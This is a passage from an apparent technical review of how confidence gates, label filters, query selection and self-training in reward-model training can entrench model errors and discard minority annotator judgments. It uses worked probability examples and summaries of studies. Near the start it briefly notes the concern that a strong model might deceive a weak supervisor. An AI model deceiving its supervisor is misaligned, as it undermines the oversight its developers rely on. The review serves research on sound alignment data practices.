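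Burns and colleagues reply that their plan doesn't require a solution to human values. They want to draw out what a model knows about narrower questions, such as whether code is secure, whether a statement is true and whether an action endangers lives. They assume this would align an AI that does research well enough to avoid catastrophe, but they say the assumption still needs testing. Lang and colleagues add that a strong model might deceive a weak supervisor, which could make their classifier unreliable. Uzunoğlu and colleagues warn that automated selection could amplify the supervisor's biases, and they call for research on whether it suppresses particular demographic or ideological viewpoints.

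The reply from Burns and colleagues is reasonable for code security, where a correct answer exists even if no reviewer can find it. It is much weaker for the self-training methods that label ordinary preference pairs, since the choice between responses in many of those pairs depends on tone, tact or taste.

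## Whether confidence gates entrench a model's errors

When a model learns from human feedback, people who disagree with it keep correcting it through the labels they supply. A confidence gate can block those corrections. An error is entrenched if it survives because the gate keeps out the evidence that would correct it, not because the task is hard or because people make the same mistake.

The argument that confidence gates entrench a model's errors depends on three claims: the model makes confident errors, the gate withholds or removes the human labels on them, and nothing else corrects them. The first is almost certainly true, since even a perfectly calibrated model makes some confident errors. Whether the other two are true depends on the gate and the kind of error.

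### Choosing questions and choosing answers

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.80 that response A is better than response B, and people label such pairs correctly 90% of the time. The model should then expect the label "A" with probability

0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.74

and the label "B" with probability 0.26. By Bayes' rule, an "A" would raise its belief in A to 0.72 / 0.74, or 0.973, and a "B" would lower it to 0.08 / 0.26, or 0.308. The average of the two, weighted by how likely each label is, comes to

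0.74 × 0.973 + 0.26 × 0.308 = 0.80

which is where the model started. The same holds for any question, however the developer chose it. If the model could predict which way an honest answer would move it on average, it should have moved already. Choosing questions therefore affects how much a model learns, but it doesn't push the model's expected belief towards either answer.

Now suppose a label filter discards every "B", and training treats the pair as if nobody had labelled it. The belief rises to 0.973 if the label is "A" and otherwise stays at 0.80:

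0.74 × 0.973 + 0.26 × 0.80 = 0.93

The rise from 0.80 to 0.93 comes entirely from the rule, not from evidence. A learner that knew the rule could treat a missing label as a "B", but ordinary training uses only the labels that remain. If the filter reverses "B" labels instead of removing them, every label becomes an "A" and the belief always rises to 0.97. Label substitution has the same effect without asking anyone, provided that training gives the model's answer as much weight as a person's. A second round would raise the belief to 0.997.

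These averages depend on the model's 0.80 being reasonable. The last column of the table shows what happens if B is better and people answer "B" nine times out of ten.

| What happens to the label | Average belief in A, if 0.80 was reasonable | Average belief in A, if B is better |
|---|---|---|
| Training uses it | 0.80 | 0.37 |
| Nobody asks for it | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| The filter drops it if it is "B" | 0.93 | 0.82 |
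| The filter reverses it if it is "B", or the model supplies an "A" | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Query selection that skips this pair leaves the error unchanged. The filter makes the model slightly more confident in A, even though 90% of people who see the pair say the opposite.

### When the choice of questions still misleads

Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth write in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (2021) that the physicist David MacKay used the Bayesian argument in 1992, when he noted the bias from selective sampling but dismissed it because of the likelihood principle. This is roughly the idea that the meaning of data doesn't depend on why someone collected it. They object that his defence assumes a well-specified model, meaning one that can represent the real pattern.

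A model too simple to represent the pattern in its data can't fit every item, so what it learns depends on which items it trains on. Suppose a reward model can score responses only by length. If people prefer the shorter response in the pairs it is unsure about and the longer one in most other pairs, training on the uncertain pairs will teach it that shorter is better. Farquhar and colleagues show this effect by fitting a straight line to data that doesn't lie on one. Active learning picked too many unusual points, which pulled the line away from the best fit to the whole pool.

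Their remedy is to weight each label according to how likely the selection rule was to ask for it. If developers label M items from a pool of N, and the item they pick at step m had a probability q of being next, its weight is

1 + (N − M) / (N − m) × (1 / ((N − m + 1) × q) − 1)

Random selection gives every item a weight of 1. With 1,000 labels from a pool of 10,000, the first item picked gets a weight of about 0.55 if it was twice as likely as average to be picked, and about 1.9 if it was half as likely.

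The weights improved the straight line but slightly harmed small neural networks that classified images. Farquhar and colleagues explain that a flexible network fits its training data too closely, so its training error understates its error on new data, while selecting hard items pushes the training error up. The two biases partly cancel, so removing only one can make the network worse. Reward models are far larger than the networks in these tests, but they are also flexible, so the bias from selecting hard items is probably not the main danger for them.

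Measuring accuracy only on the selected items is the more serious problem. Suppose a model is unsure about 1,000 of 10,000 pairs and gets 400 of them wrong, and gets 1,000 of the 9,000 confident pairs wrong. Its accuracy is 86% overall but only 60% on the pairs that query selection sends to people. Farquhar and colleagues recommend using their weights to correct evaluations, where overfitting no longer matters. But the correction works fully only if every item has some chance of selection. A gate with a fixed threshold never selects the 9,000 confident pairs, so reweighting the other 1,000 labels cannot correct for the errors in those pairs.

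### A thousand confident errors

Suppose those 1,000 confident errors all concern one type of item, such as honest admissions of ignorance that the model ranks below polished guesses. People again label 90% of pairs correctly. The gates leave very different training data for this type:

| Gate | Correct labels | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 100 |
| Query selection by smallest margin | 0 | 0 |
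| Dropping labels the model disagrees with | 0 | 100 |
| Reversing labels the model disagrees with | 0 | 1,000 |
| Label substitution | 0 | 1,000 |

The filter that drops labels removes the 900 correct ones, because they contradict the model, and keeps the 100 wrong ones, because they agree with it. On the 8,000 confident pairs that the model gets right, it keeps 7,200 correct labels and drops 800 wrong ones. Label accuracy, the usual measure of success, therefore rises from 90% to 98.6% across all 9,000 pairs, even though it falls from 90% to zero on the type that the model gets wrong. A filter can improve a dataset on average, as several did in the experiments described earlier, and still remove every label that would correct a particular mistake.

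Some gates don't withhold this evidence. Muldrew and colleagues' largest-gap rule would send some of these errors to people. Even the smallest-margin rule may reach them eventually, if labels on similar pairs make the model less sure. A filter that drops only pairs with small gaps would keep all 1,000 labels, 900 of them correct. A filter that takes its confidence from a second model removes the correct labels only where the second model makes the same mistake. In Skywork-Reward-V2, careful human checking made such shared mistakes less likely.

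Label substitution entrenches errors more consistently, because it replaces the supervisor's label with the model's answer whenever the model's confidence passes a threshold, even if that answer is wrong. The confidence loss, which blends the model's answer with the supervisor's label, is milder but can still favour the error.

### Whether other labels correct the error

The main weakness in the argument for entrenchment is that a label on one item also changes the model's answers to others, because all its answers share the same parameters. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) tests this most directly, using an extreme form of label substitution with no confidence threshold. A language model answers each maths problem 16 times, and reinforcement learning rewards the answers that match the most common one, even when that answer is wrong.

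A wrong label hardly affects the model's output on its own problem. At ordinary batch sizes, a problem's own label accounted for less than 1% of the change in that output, and the rest came from other problems in the batch. In the first batch, the most common answer was wrong on 76 problems, but the researchers estimated that the update made a correct answer more likely on 82% of them.

What matters is whether the errors push the model in the same direction. A hundred errors of equal size that push in unrelated directions add up to only about ten times the push of one, whereas a hundred that agree add up to a hundred times. Correct labels do share a direction, so in a large batch they outweigh scattered errors. For random errors, the expected effect is easy to work out. If each reward of 0 or 1 flips with probability ε, its expected value becomes

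(1 − ε) × r + ε × (1 − r) = ε + (1 − 2ε) × r

where r is the correct reward. The method subtracts the average reward for each problem, which removes the first ε. What remains is the correct update, multiplied by 1 − 2ε. With 30% of rewards wrong, the model takes steps 40% as long in the same direction.

Wilson and colleagues compared random errors with errors that follow a rule. Their rule marked the longest correct responses as wrong and the shortest incorrect ones as right. The table shows the cosine between the resulting update and the update from correct labels, corrected for sampling noise. A value of 1 means the two updates point in the same direction, and a negative value means training moves the model away from the correct answers.

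| Share of wrong rewards | Random errors | Errors that follow the length rule |
|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| About 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| About 31% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Estimates can be slightly above 1 by chance. The majority vote was wrong on 7.5% of responses and scored 1.00, so its errors behaved like random ones. Choosing the answer with the highest combined confidence scored 0.975, a small but systematic deviation.

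Training on the model's own labels also corrected some errors. Of 134 hard test problems, 66 had a wrong majority answer at the start. After 20 training steps, 13 of those 66 had a correct one, about three times as many as chance variation would produce, although the model hadn't trained on any of them. On all 500 test problems, the accuracy of the majority answer rose from 74.7% to 77.2% when the model trained on its own labels, but to 84.5% when it trained on correct ones.

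These runs were short and used one model. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) found that longer training with similar methods gave worse results. In the paper's theory, each full round of majority-vote training multiplies the odds of the majority answer by a constant, much as each substituted label did in the belief calculation. If the constant is 2.7, an answer that the model gives 80% of the time goes to 92% after one round and 97% after two, whether or not it is right. *Co-RL* (2026) derives that training on the model's own majority vote raises the probability of the correct answer if it starts above 50% and lowers it if it starts below.

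He and colleagues then trained a small model on 25 maths problems, one at a time, with a reward for confident answers. On 22 of them, the model kept its first answer and became more confident in it. Two answers changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. When a model trains on a single problem, there are no other examples to counteract a bad label. Yet when the researchers trained the model separately on six problems it mostly got wrong, it learned to solve two others it had never trained on.

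On a full dataset of about 17,000 problems, majority-vote training at first matched training on correct answers. Later, the model's answers to each problem agreed more and more while its accuracy fell. Under the most stable settings, this collapse came after about 1,000 steps, 50 times as many as in the runs that repaired errors. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) supports the view that shared errors cause the collapse. Removing a direction the problems had in common prevented collapse, and restoring it brought collapse back.

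Scattered errors may therefore correct themselves, at least for a while, but an error that affects a whole type of item is much less likely to. The 1,000 errors in the example are of this second kind. Self-correction may also be unusually easy on maths problems, because wrong answers to different problems have little in common, whereas a reward model that overrates confident prose makes the same mistake on many pairs.

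### Who gains from self-training

If a model is systematically worse on some kinds of item, self-training should help those items least. Zhu, Luo and Liu (2021), in *The Rich Get Richer*, tested this on image and text classification with three methods that learn from a few human labels and many of the model's own. They measured each group's gain with a benefit ratio:

benefit ratio = (accuracy after self-training − accuracy before) / (accuracy with all correct labels − accuracy before)

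This measure has the same form as the performance gap recovered, but it compares a model with an earlier version of itself and is calculated separately for each group. A negative value means self-training made the model worse for that group.

Groups with higher initial accuracy tended to gain more, even when every group had the same number of examples. In one test with pictures of animals and vehicles, the model started with high accuracy on cars and kept improving, while its accuracy on dogs stayed low. When some classes had fewer labels than others, its accuracy on dogs fell.

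Zhu and colleagues trace this to the errors of the first model. More data reduces the error that comes from having a small sample, but wrong pseudo-labels add error. Their approximate formula is

benefit ratio ≈ 1 − (pseudo-label error / reduction in sampling error)

If the extra data would reduce a group's sampling error by 0.25, the ratio is 0.6 when the model mislabels 10% of the group's items and −0.2 when it mislabels 30%. The formula compares upper limits on the error, so it is more useful for explaining the pattern than for predicting any one group's result.

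They also classified online comments as toxic or not, and divided them into eight groups by the label and by which of four racial or ethnic identities each comment mentioned. Balancing the groups and adding labels both seemed to help:

| Human-labelled comments | Lowest benefit ratio | Highest benefit ratio | Groups that lost accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400, unbalanced | −14% | 29% | 3 of 8 |
| 400, labelled data balanced | −11% | 34% | 2 of 8 |
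| 400, all data balanced | −7% | 41% | 1 of 8 |
| 800, all data balanced | 4% | 25% | None |

The groups that lost accuracy changed from row to row. In the unbalanced data, they included toxic comments that mentioned white people and non-toxic ones that mentioned Black people. Some of this variation is probably chance, since there were so few labels, and the last row changes the number of labels as well as the balance. Not all the methods used a confidence threshold, so the results are about self-training in general more than any particular gate.

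*Fairness Without Labels* (2025) reports that, in experiments on classifying gender from photographs of faces, a higher confidence threshold improved the pseudo-labels and limited the spread of bias, but a lower one helped to keep examples of the under-represented class. Its remedy is to balance the pseudo-labels between the classes.

More recent work shows that easy items can crowd out hard ones even when every answer is correct. In *Counteracting Matthew Effect in Self-Improvement of LVLMs through Head-Tail Re-balancing*, Guo, Xi and colleagues (2025) had vision-language models solve maths problems several times, kept the solutions whose final answer matched the key, and retrained the models on them. The original problems were spread fairly evenly over five levels of difficulty. In the model-generated data, the easiest level made up 51.1% and the hardest was almost absent. With each round,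 the problems the model always solved took up a larger share of the data.

The answer key rejected false answers, so this isn't strictly entrenchment. But checking labels doesn't by itself stop training from neglecting problems that are hard for a model. Guo and colleagues tried limiting the number of solutions per problem, repeating the rare ones, and generating more attempts at problems the model often failed. Their remedies beat ordinary self-training by 3.86 percentage points on average.

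Query selection can have the opposite effect, because a model is often unsure about items it has seen too rarely. In *Can Active Learning Preemptively Mitigate Fairness Issues?*, Branchaud-Charron, Atighehchian and colleagues (2021) trained models to distinguish two letters in synthetic images, some red and some blue. In one dataset, each colour usually appeared with one letter, which gave the model a misleading shortcut. In the other, one colour was rare. The selection rule picked the images whose labels were expected to be most informative, and it had no access to the colour groups.

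| Dataset and selection | Accuracy | Gap between colours, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading colour, random selection | 87.2% | 10.7 |
| Misleading colour, expected information | 91.7% | 3.6 |
| Rare colour, random selection | 88.5% | 4.7 |
| Rare colour, expected information | 94.1% | 2.1 |

When the colour was misleading, sampling equal numbers of red and blue images left a gap of 10.3 points, so query selection did more than balance the colours. The experiment used clean labels, simple images and only three random starts, but it is still good evidence that a gate can correct a bias if the model's uncertainty reveals where the bias lies. The model's uncertainty would not reveal this for the 1,000 confident errors.

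### Random audits and inverse-probability weights

The simplest way to find confident errors is a random audit, in which people label a random sample of the items that the gate would have kept from them. Take the 10,000 pairs again, of which 9,000 skip human review, including the 1,000 errors. If each of the 9,000 has a 2% chance of entering the audit, the audit costs about 180 labels and should find about 20 of the errors. Each audited pair stands for 50 pairs, since its chance of selection was one in fifty, so 20 errors imply a total of 1,000. The standard deviation of the number found is

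√(1,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 4.4

and multiplying by 50 gives an estimate of 1,000 errors, give or take about 220.

Dividing by the chance of selection in this way is called inverse-probability weighting. It also corrects the earlier accuracy estimate. The 400 errors among the 1,000 pairs that people always review each have a weight of 1, and the 20 errors found in the audit each have a weight of 50, so the estimated error rate is (400 + 1,000) / 10,000, or 14%, which is the true rate.

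This calculation assumes that the auditors are always right. If they are right 90% of the time, they will disagree with the model on about 18 of the 20 errors and on 16 of the 160 pairs that it got right. Weighting all 34 disagreements by 50 suggests 1,700 errors. Developers who know the 90% figure can correct for it:

(1,700 − 0.1 × 9,000) / 0.8 = 1,000

but the margin grows from about 220 to about 360. Having several people label each audited pair would narrow it again, at a higher cost.

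Developers might prefer to spend the 180 labels where the model is least sure. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, worked out how to do this when the aim is to estimate an average, such as a politician's approval rating. Every item gets some chance π of selection, based on the model's uncertainty. The estimate starts from the model's predictions and adds a correction for each item that someone labels:

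correction = (label − prediction) / π

On average this gives the right answer however bad the predictions are, as long as π is never zero, but bad confidence increases the variance. In an estimate of the total number of errors, each wrong prediction adds 1/π − 1 to the variance, or 49 if π is 2% and 999 if π is 0.1%. If the model's confidence gives each of the 1,000 errors only a 0.1% chance of being labeled, the margin is about 1,000 instead of 220, and there is a 37% chance that the labels include none of the errors.

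Zrnic and Candès therefore mix the two approaches:

π = (1 − τ) × chance based on uncertainty + τ × equal chance for every item

With τ at 0.5, their default when labels arrive one at a time, each confident error's chance of being labeled rises from 0.1% to 1.05%, and the margin of error shrinks to about 310. That margin is still wider than a purely random audit would give, but half the labels still go to items the model is unsure about. Where the model's uncertainty was informative, their method needed over 80% fewer labels than classical methods for the same precision.

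When a model's uncertainty is not informative, asking people for feedback where the model is least certain can be worse than asking at random. Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025) showed this in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, using a survey about a presidential candidate and a model with too little training data to judge its own uncertainty. They then combined the two methods, choosing the mix by estimating where the model's errors were and allowing for mistakes in that estimate. The combination did better than either method alone, and in theory it should never do worse than random sampling when the sample is large.

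After an audit finds an error, the model still has to be trained to correct it. On the type the model gets wrong, the audit should produce about 18 correct labels and two wrong ones. If each is given a weight of 50, they count as much in training as the 900 correct and 100 wrong labels that people would have given without a gate. But a few heavily weighted labels can make training unstable, and Farquhar and colleagues' results suggest that such weights may not help neural networks. Once an audit shows that the errors are all of one type, it is probably better to send more pairs of that type to people. Either way, the audit labels have to bypass the label filter, which would otherwise drop the 18 correct ones and keep the two wrong ones.

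Audits are also poor at finding rare errors. If the model made only 100 confident errors, a 2% audit would have a 13% chance of missing all of them. With 10 errors, the chance would be 82%.

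## Whether confidence gates hide minority judgments

A person's label may contradict a model's prediction because the person made a mistake they would withdraw on reflection (label noise) or because their considered judgment differs from the majority's (dissent). A confidence gate compares the label only with the model's prediction, so it treats both the same way. How much it harms minorities depends on how many of the labels it excludes are dissent.

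### Two populations with the same labels

Two hypothetical populations compare response A with response B. In the careless population, everyone prefers A but chooses B by mistake 30% of the time. In the divided population, nobody makes mistakes, but a fixed 30% of people prefer B.

If developers collect one anonymous label per pair, about 30% of the labels will be "B" in both populations. Asking ten different people to label the same pair doesn't help, because the number of "B" answers follows the same distribution in both populations. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* proves this for any finite set of anonymous choices between two responses, however many pairs it covers. Developers can learn the average preference from such labels, but not why people disagree. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) gives a related proof that a broad class of statistical methods can't reliably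 estimate how much preferences vary between people without information about who gave which label.

Repeated labels from identified people do tell the two populations apart:

| | Careless population | Divided population |
|---|---|---|
| Share of labels that are "B" | 30% | 30% |
| Chance that two different people disagree | 42% | 42% |
| Chance that one person, asked twice, changes their answer | 42% | 0% |
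| Chance that a person who answered "B" does so again | 30% | 100% |

Developers don't need many repeats. If they ask ten people the same question twice and nobody changes their answer, the population is almost certainly not the careless one, where this would happen only 0.4% of the time.

Real populations are a mixture. If q is a person's own chance of answering "B", then

chance that two people disagree − chance that one person changes their answer = 2 × variance of q

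The variance is zero in the careless population and 0.21 in the divided one. If people contradicted each other 42% of the time and themselves 20% of the time, the variance would be 0.11, so about half of the disagreement would be lasting.

### How much of the minority survives

Developers who don't know which population they have may still clean the labels. The table shows what happens to the 30% under four rules. The last column gives the reward gap between A and B that best fits the remaining labels in a Bradley-Terry model.

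| Rule | Pairs kept | Share of kept labels that are "B" | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep one label per pair | 100% | 30% | 0.85 |
| Take the majority vote of three people | 100% | 21.6% | 1.29 |
| Keep a pair only if three people agree | 37% | 7.3% | 2.54 |
| Drop single labels that contradict a model favouring A | 70% | 0% | No finite value |

B wins a majority vote if exactly two of the three people choose it, or if all three do:

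3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.189 + 0.027 = 0.216

Three people all choose A with probability 0.7³, or 0.343, and all choose B with probability 0.3³, or 0.027. A rule that keeps only the pairs on which all three agree therefore keeps 37% of pairs, and B is the choice in 7.3% of those (0.027 / 0.37). The model-based filter needs only one label per pair, but it removes every B label. Reversing the B labels or replacing them with the model's answer also leaves none.

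Developers want this result in the careless population, where the error rate falls from 30% to zero, but in the divided population the same rule removes the view of three people in ten. Accuracy on a test set of majority labels would improve in both.

Whether a filter removes every "B" label depends on its cut-off and on how the model was trained. If 30% of people choose "B", a model that had learned this split would give "B" a probability of 0.3. A cut-off of 0.5 would then drop every "B" label, while a cut-off of 0.2 would keep them all. A model trained on majority votes of three people would give "B" a probability of 0.216, which still passes the lower cut-off. With majority votes of five, the probability would be 0.163, so even the 0.2 cut-off would drop every "B" label.

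Keeping the labels doesn't guarantee that they influence the final model. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) warns that optimising a language model against a learned reward can amplify biases in the preference data. Suppose the language model starts out equally likely to give response A or B, and training includes the usual penalty, with weight β, for drifting from that starting point. Ideally, the trained model would give A more often than B by a factor of e^(gap/β), where the gap is the difference between their learned rewards. The unfiltered labels produce a reward gap of 0.85, so the ratio is 7 to 3 if β is 1, but almost 5,000 to 1 if β is 0.1.

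A single reward model can sideline a minority even without a confidence gate. But a gate also removes the evidence that the minority exists, which developers would need to train a fairer model.

### How much real disagreement is dissent

Zhang and colleagues found that reward models barely distinguish pairs of responses that divided annotators from pairs they agreed on. They also read samples of the divided pairs from their two datasets and sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories, allowing more than one per pair. The most common was length, which played a part in 38% of the sampled pairs from one dataset and 44% from the other. For example, annotators split over whether a question about gold and silver necklaces deserved 356 words or 53. Errors in the responses, which some annotators may have missed, played a part in 14% and 24%. The researchers conclude that most disagreements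 come from individual tastes or unclear prompts, not from annotators' mistakes, but they inferred this from the text of the responses without asking anyone to label a pair twice.

Two studies from June 2026 examine what gets lost when developers reduce several people's judgments to one. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to judge AI responses to 107 questions about subjects such as religion, language and work. Each question had three responses, and three participants marked each response as acceptable or not. Participants could accept as many as they liked.

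On 85 of the 107 questions, or 79%, at least two responses were acceptable to a majority. A method that keeps only the most accepted response would discard the others. On a question about using Malay in a private company, for example, all three participants accepted a pragmatic answer about corporate life, and two also accepted an answer about national identity.

The 79% doesn't by itself show that the discarded responses express distinct points of view, because it follows from how often participants accepted responses. They accepted 625 of 963, or 65%. If each judgment had been random and independent, with a 65% chance of "acceptable", about 80% of questions would still have had two or more winners. The participants' written reasons are better evidence, as is the finding that people who accepted more responses were no less likely to agree with the majority.

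The discarded responses also had majority support, so the study isn't mainly about minorities. It is relevant here because a forced choice can create a conflict where none exists. Someone who finds both A and B acceptable still has to choose one. If they pick B, a filter that favours A will count the label as a disagreement.

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) studies outright disagreement using HateXplain, a collection of 20,148 social media posts. Three crowdworkers labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and they disagreed on almost half of the posts. In 42.6% of the disputed test posts, all three agreed that the post was harmful but disagreed over whether it was hateful or merely offensive.

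The researchers trained BERT, a language model, on the majority labels. It matched the majority on 80% of the undisputed posts and 58% of the disputed ones. When it was wrong on posts disputed between "hateful" and "offensive", its average confidence was 0.71. That leaves 0.29 for the other two labels combined, so a filter with a cut-off of 0.5 would reject either one.

HateXplain's crowdworkers also highlighted the words that justified their labels, so the researchers could check whether people who disagreed had simply misread the posts. For each pair who disagreed over "hateful" and "offensive", they divided the number of words both had highlighted by the number at least one had highlighted. The result was above 0.5 for 58% of these pairs, and some pairs had highlighted exactly the same words. On average, the highlights of people who disagreed overlapped about as much as those of people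 who agreed. Misreading is therefore an unlikely explanation for most of the disagreement, but the labels may not have been stable, since the same person might read the same words a week later and decide differently. Muhumuza and colleagues accept that three labels per post aren't enough to separate lasting differences from noise.

Neither study tested a confidence gate or trained a reward model. Both concern aggregation, the step that combines several people's judgments. They support the case against gates only by inference. The inference is that if majority voting discards considered judgments, a filter trained on its results will probably discard more.

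### Unstable answers and plain mistakes

The opposing view is that much of this variation comes from people answering questions on which they have no real opinion, rather than from dissent. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that such answers are common, as survey researchers have known since the 1960s. They looked for cases in which one person had rated very similar content more than once.

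PRISM, a dataset in which people from many countries rated conversations with AI models, yielded 683 such pairs of ratings. In 136 of them, or 20%, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. In PluriHarms, where people rated how harmful a prompt was, the share was 36%, though the paired prompts were less alike. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another scored two versions of a request to sabotage a nuclear reactor at 100 and 0.

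Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 of the PRISM contradictions in which the prompt, response and model were identical. They judged that the person had no real preference in 25 cases, had made one up on the spot in 14, had misunderstood or misread something in four, and had a genuine but unsettled view in one. These figures apply only to the contradictions, because the researchers had already excluded consistent answers.

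Some labels are also plainly wrong. One ranked "That's a tough one" above a paragraph of sensible study advice, and calling that label a minority viewpoint would not help anyone.

This is a strong argument against treating every contradiction as a value worth preserving, but it doesn't justify using a model's confidence to decide which ones to discard. Ghafouri and colleagues identify unstable answers by comparing each person's answers with one another, whereas a confidence gate compares them with a model's. A person can consistently disagree with a model or agree with it by chance.

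Even a filter based on consistency can change which opinions count. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average. Removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues see this as a sign that unstable answers bias the data towards permissiveness. But someone who rates almost every prompt near 100 has little room to vary, so the rating scale may partly explain the link between inconsistency and lower ratings. If so, the filter would favour strict raters whether or not their judgments were more considered. The researchers leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

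Consistent labels don't prove that two annotators disagree about values either. One may always take "helpful" to mean informative, and the other may always take it to mean emotionally supportive. Both would pass a repeat test while answering different questions. Clearer instructions could resolve this kind of disagreement, but keeping both sets of labels would only preserve the confusion.

### How query selection treats divided pairs

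Query selection determines how many labels a pair that people disagree on receives, though it doesn't discard any. Suppose people split evenly on a pair, and a model starts by treating every possible split as equally likely. The table shows how the model's prediction and the expected information from another label change as equal numbers of "A" and "B" answers arrive.

| Labels so far | Predicted probability of "A" | Expected information from one more label |
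|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.279 bits |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.058 bits |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.007 bits |

The smallest-margin rule uses only the middle column, so it would still rank this pair first after 100 labels. If it can't select the same pair again, it will select similar ones. A rule based on expected information switches to other pairs once the split is known, because it distinguishes the model's uncertainty from disagreement among people.

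Van der Meer, Falk and colleagues (2024) saw the margin problem in practice in *Annotator-Centric Active Learning for Subjective NLP Tasks*. When they chose the most uncertain items from a set of tweets labelled for moral content, the model initially became worse at predicting individual annotators. The rule kept selecting the same tweets for more labels, and their annotators were never going to agree.

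Repeated questions can reveal the size of the minority, but only if developers record the split. If they keep only the majority choice, they pay for 100 judgments and lose the record of disagreement. An information-based rule has a different weakness, because it also stops asking when the model is confident but wrong about the split.

*Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (Gruber, Alber and colleagues, 2025) describes a rule that could find such pairs. Developers train a separate model to predict how much people will disagree, then select the items where this prediction differs most from the main model's uncertainty. A prediction of 0.95 from the main model has an entropy of 0.29 bits, while an even split among people has an entropy of 1 bit. The difference of 0.71 bits would rank such a pair near the top, whereas a pair that both models predicted to be evenly split would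 score zero. The rule depends on the second model's ability to detect disagreement, which the reward models and AI raters tested so far have mostly done badly.

### Recording who gave each label

Developers can avoid merging people's views by training a model to predict each annotator's labels separately. In *Dealing with Disagreements*, Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) gave a shared language model a separate output layer, or head, for each annotator. Each label trains the shared model and the head of the annotator who gave it, but no other head.

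They point out that majority voting can create noise. Two posts containing the same phrase can get contradictory majority labels, even when every annotator is consistent, if most of the people labeling one post find the phrase offensive and most of those labeling the other don't. Across seven tasks, one on hate speech and six on emotions, the separate heads predicted the majority label as well as or better than a model trained on majority labels. Disagreement between the heads also tracked disagreement between people better than ordinary measures of uncertainty did.

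Training a head for each person takes many labels. *ACTOR* (Wang and Plank, 2023) uses query selection to reduce the number needed. The method can choose a post and the person who should label it, for example by finding the head that is least certain. Another version combines all the heads' outputs and picks the posts where the combined prediction is most uncertain. This version worked fairly well on both hate speech datasets tested, while the results of selecting by individual heads' uncertainty depended on the dataset.

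*ACTOR* came close to the results of full training with about 30% of the labels. One version reached 94% of the full model's score at predicting the majority label. However, Wang and Plank simulated the process with existing labels. A real project would need to know who each annotator was and keep the same people available long enough to train a model head for each of them. Those heads may not represent anyone outside the original group.

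Muhumuza and colleagues' results are less encouraging. They trained separate heads for 106 HateXplain annotators, and accuracy on disputed posts fell from 58% to 55%. Average confidence on errors at the boundary between "hateful" and "offensive" also fell, from 0.71 to 0.50, which would at least make those errors easier for a gate to detect. But they averaged the heads to get each answer and counted only the majority label as correct. The test shows that separate heads don't help predict the majority label on disputed posts, but it is weak evidence about whether they preserve minority views.

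Most developers who use public preference data can't try any of this. According to Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *Position*, the major public datasets either have one annotator per item or merge several people's labels into one. The first public release of HelpSteer2, a dataset that Zhang and colleagues studied, left out the items with the most disagreement. Xu and colleagues recommend publishing each annotator's labels. They also suggest that AI systems that have to reach a single decision should record the opposing views too, as courts do with dissenting opinions.

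Some methods don't require knowing who the annotators are. One, from *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025), trains a set of reward models so that the share scoring A above B matches the share of annotators who prefer A. If 30% of annotators choose B, about three in ten reward models should score B higher. This preserves the minority's preference in the divided population, but it would produce the same share of models favoring B in the careless population, where no group holds that preference.

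### Choosing whom to ask

Van der Meer and colleagues select annotators as well as items, and try to give minority and majority views equal weight. One of their rules picks the annotator who has most often given the label that is rarest so far. Another picks the annotator whose labelling history differs most from those of the other available annotators. They measure success partly by how well the model predicts the labels of the 10% of annotators it predicts worst. They base this measure on the philosopher John Rawls's argument that a fair society does as well as possible by its worst-off members.

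The clearest results come from 990 chatbot conversations, each rated for safety by an average of 73 people. The table compares three ways to collect labels when the conversations are chosen at random. Error is the distance between the predicted and actual distributions of labels.

| Whose labels are collected | Labels saved | Overall error | Error for the worst-predicted tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
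| Everyone's | None | 0.105 | 0.479 |
| One random person's at a time | 37% | 0.100 | 0.453 |
| The most different person's at a time | 30% | 0.142 | 0.370 |

Most of the saving came from asking one person at a time, not from choosing that person carefully. Picking the most different person improved predictions for the annotators whom the model predicted worst, but made predictions less accurate overall. It also exaggerated disagreement. Near the end of data collection, its labels showed about the right level of disagreement on 17% of conversations, compared with 64% for random choice.

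The method needs a large and varied group of annotators. On two other datasets, with only three or four labels per item, choosing annotators had little advantage over ordinary active learning. One of those datasets had about 8,000 annotators in total, so the number of people available for each item seems to be what matters. Van der Meer and colleagues also warn that their rules can give too much weight to very small minorities or to noise.

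The exaggeration arises because choosing people for the answers they are likely to give pushes a model's expected belief towards those answers, while choosing which question to ask doesn't push it towards either answer. In the divided population, a rule that gave half of its questions to people who prefer B would collect 50% "B" labels instead of 30%. Developers could correct for this by giving each "B" label a weight of 0.6 and each "A" label a weight of 1.4, provided they knew how likely the rule was to choose each kind of person.

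### Keeping labels because a model disagrees

A label filter can also keep the labels a model disagrees with and drop those it already predicts. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) uses a general reward model this way to train a reward model for one country. The rationale is that the labels the general model gets wrong contain what is distinctive about that country's preferences.

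They then reduce the influence of the strongest contradictions, which they consider more likely to be errors or extreme views. Each label gets a weight of

weight = min(e^(m/β), 1)

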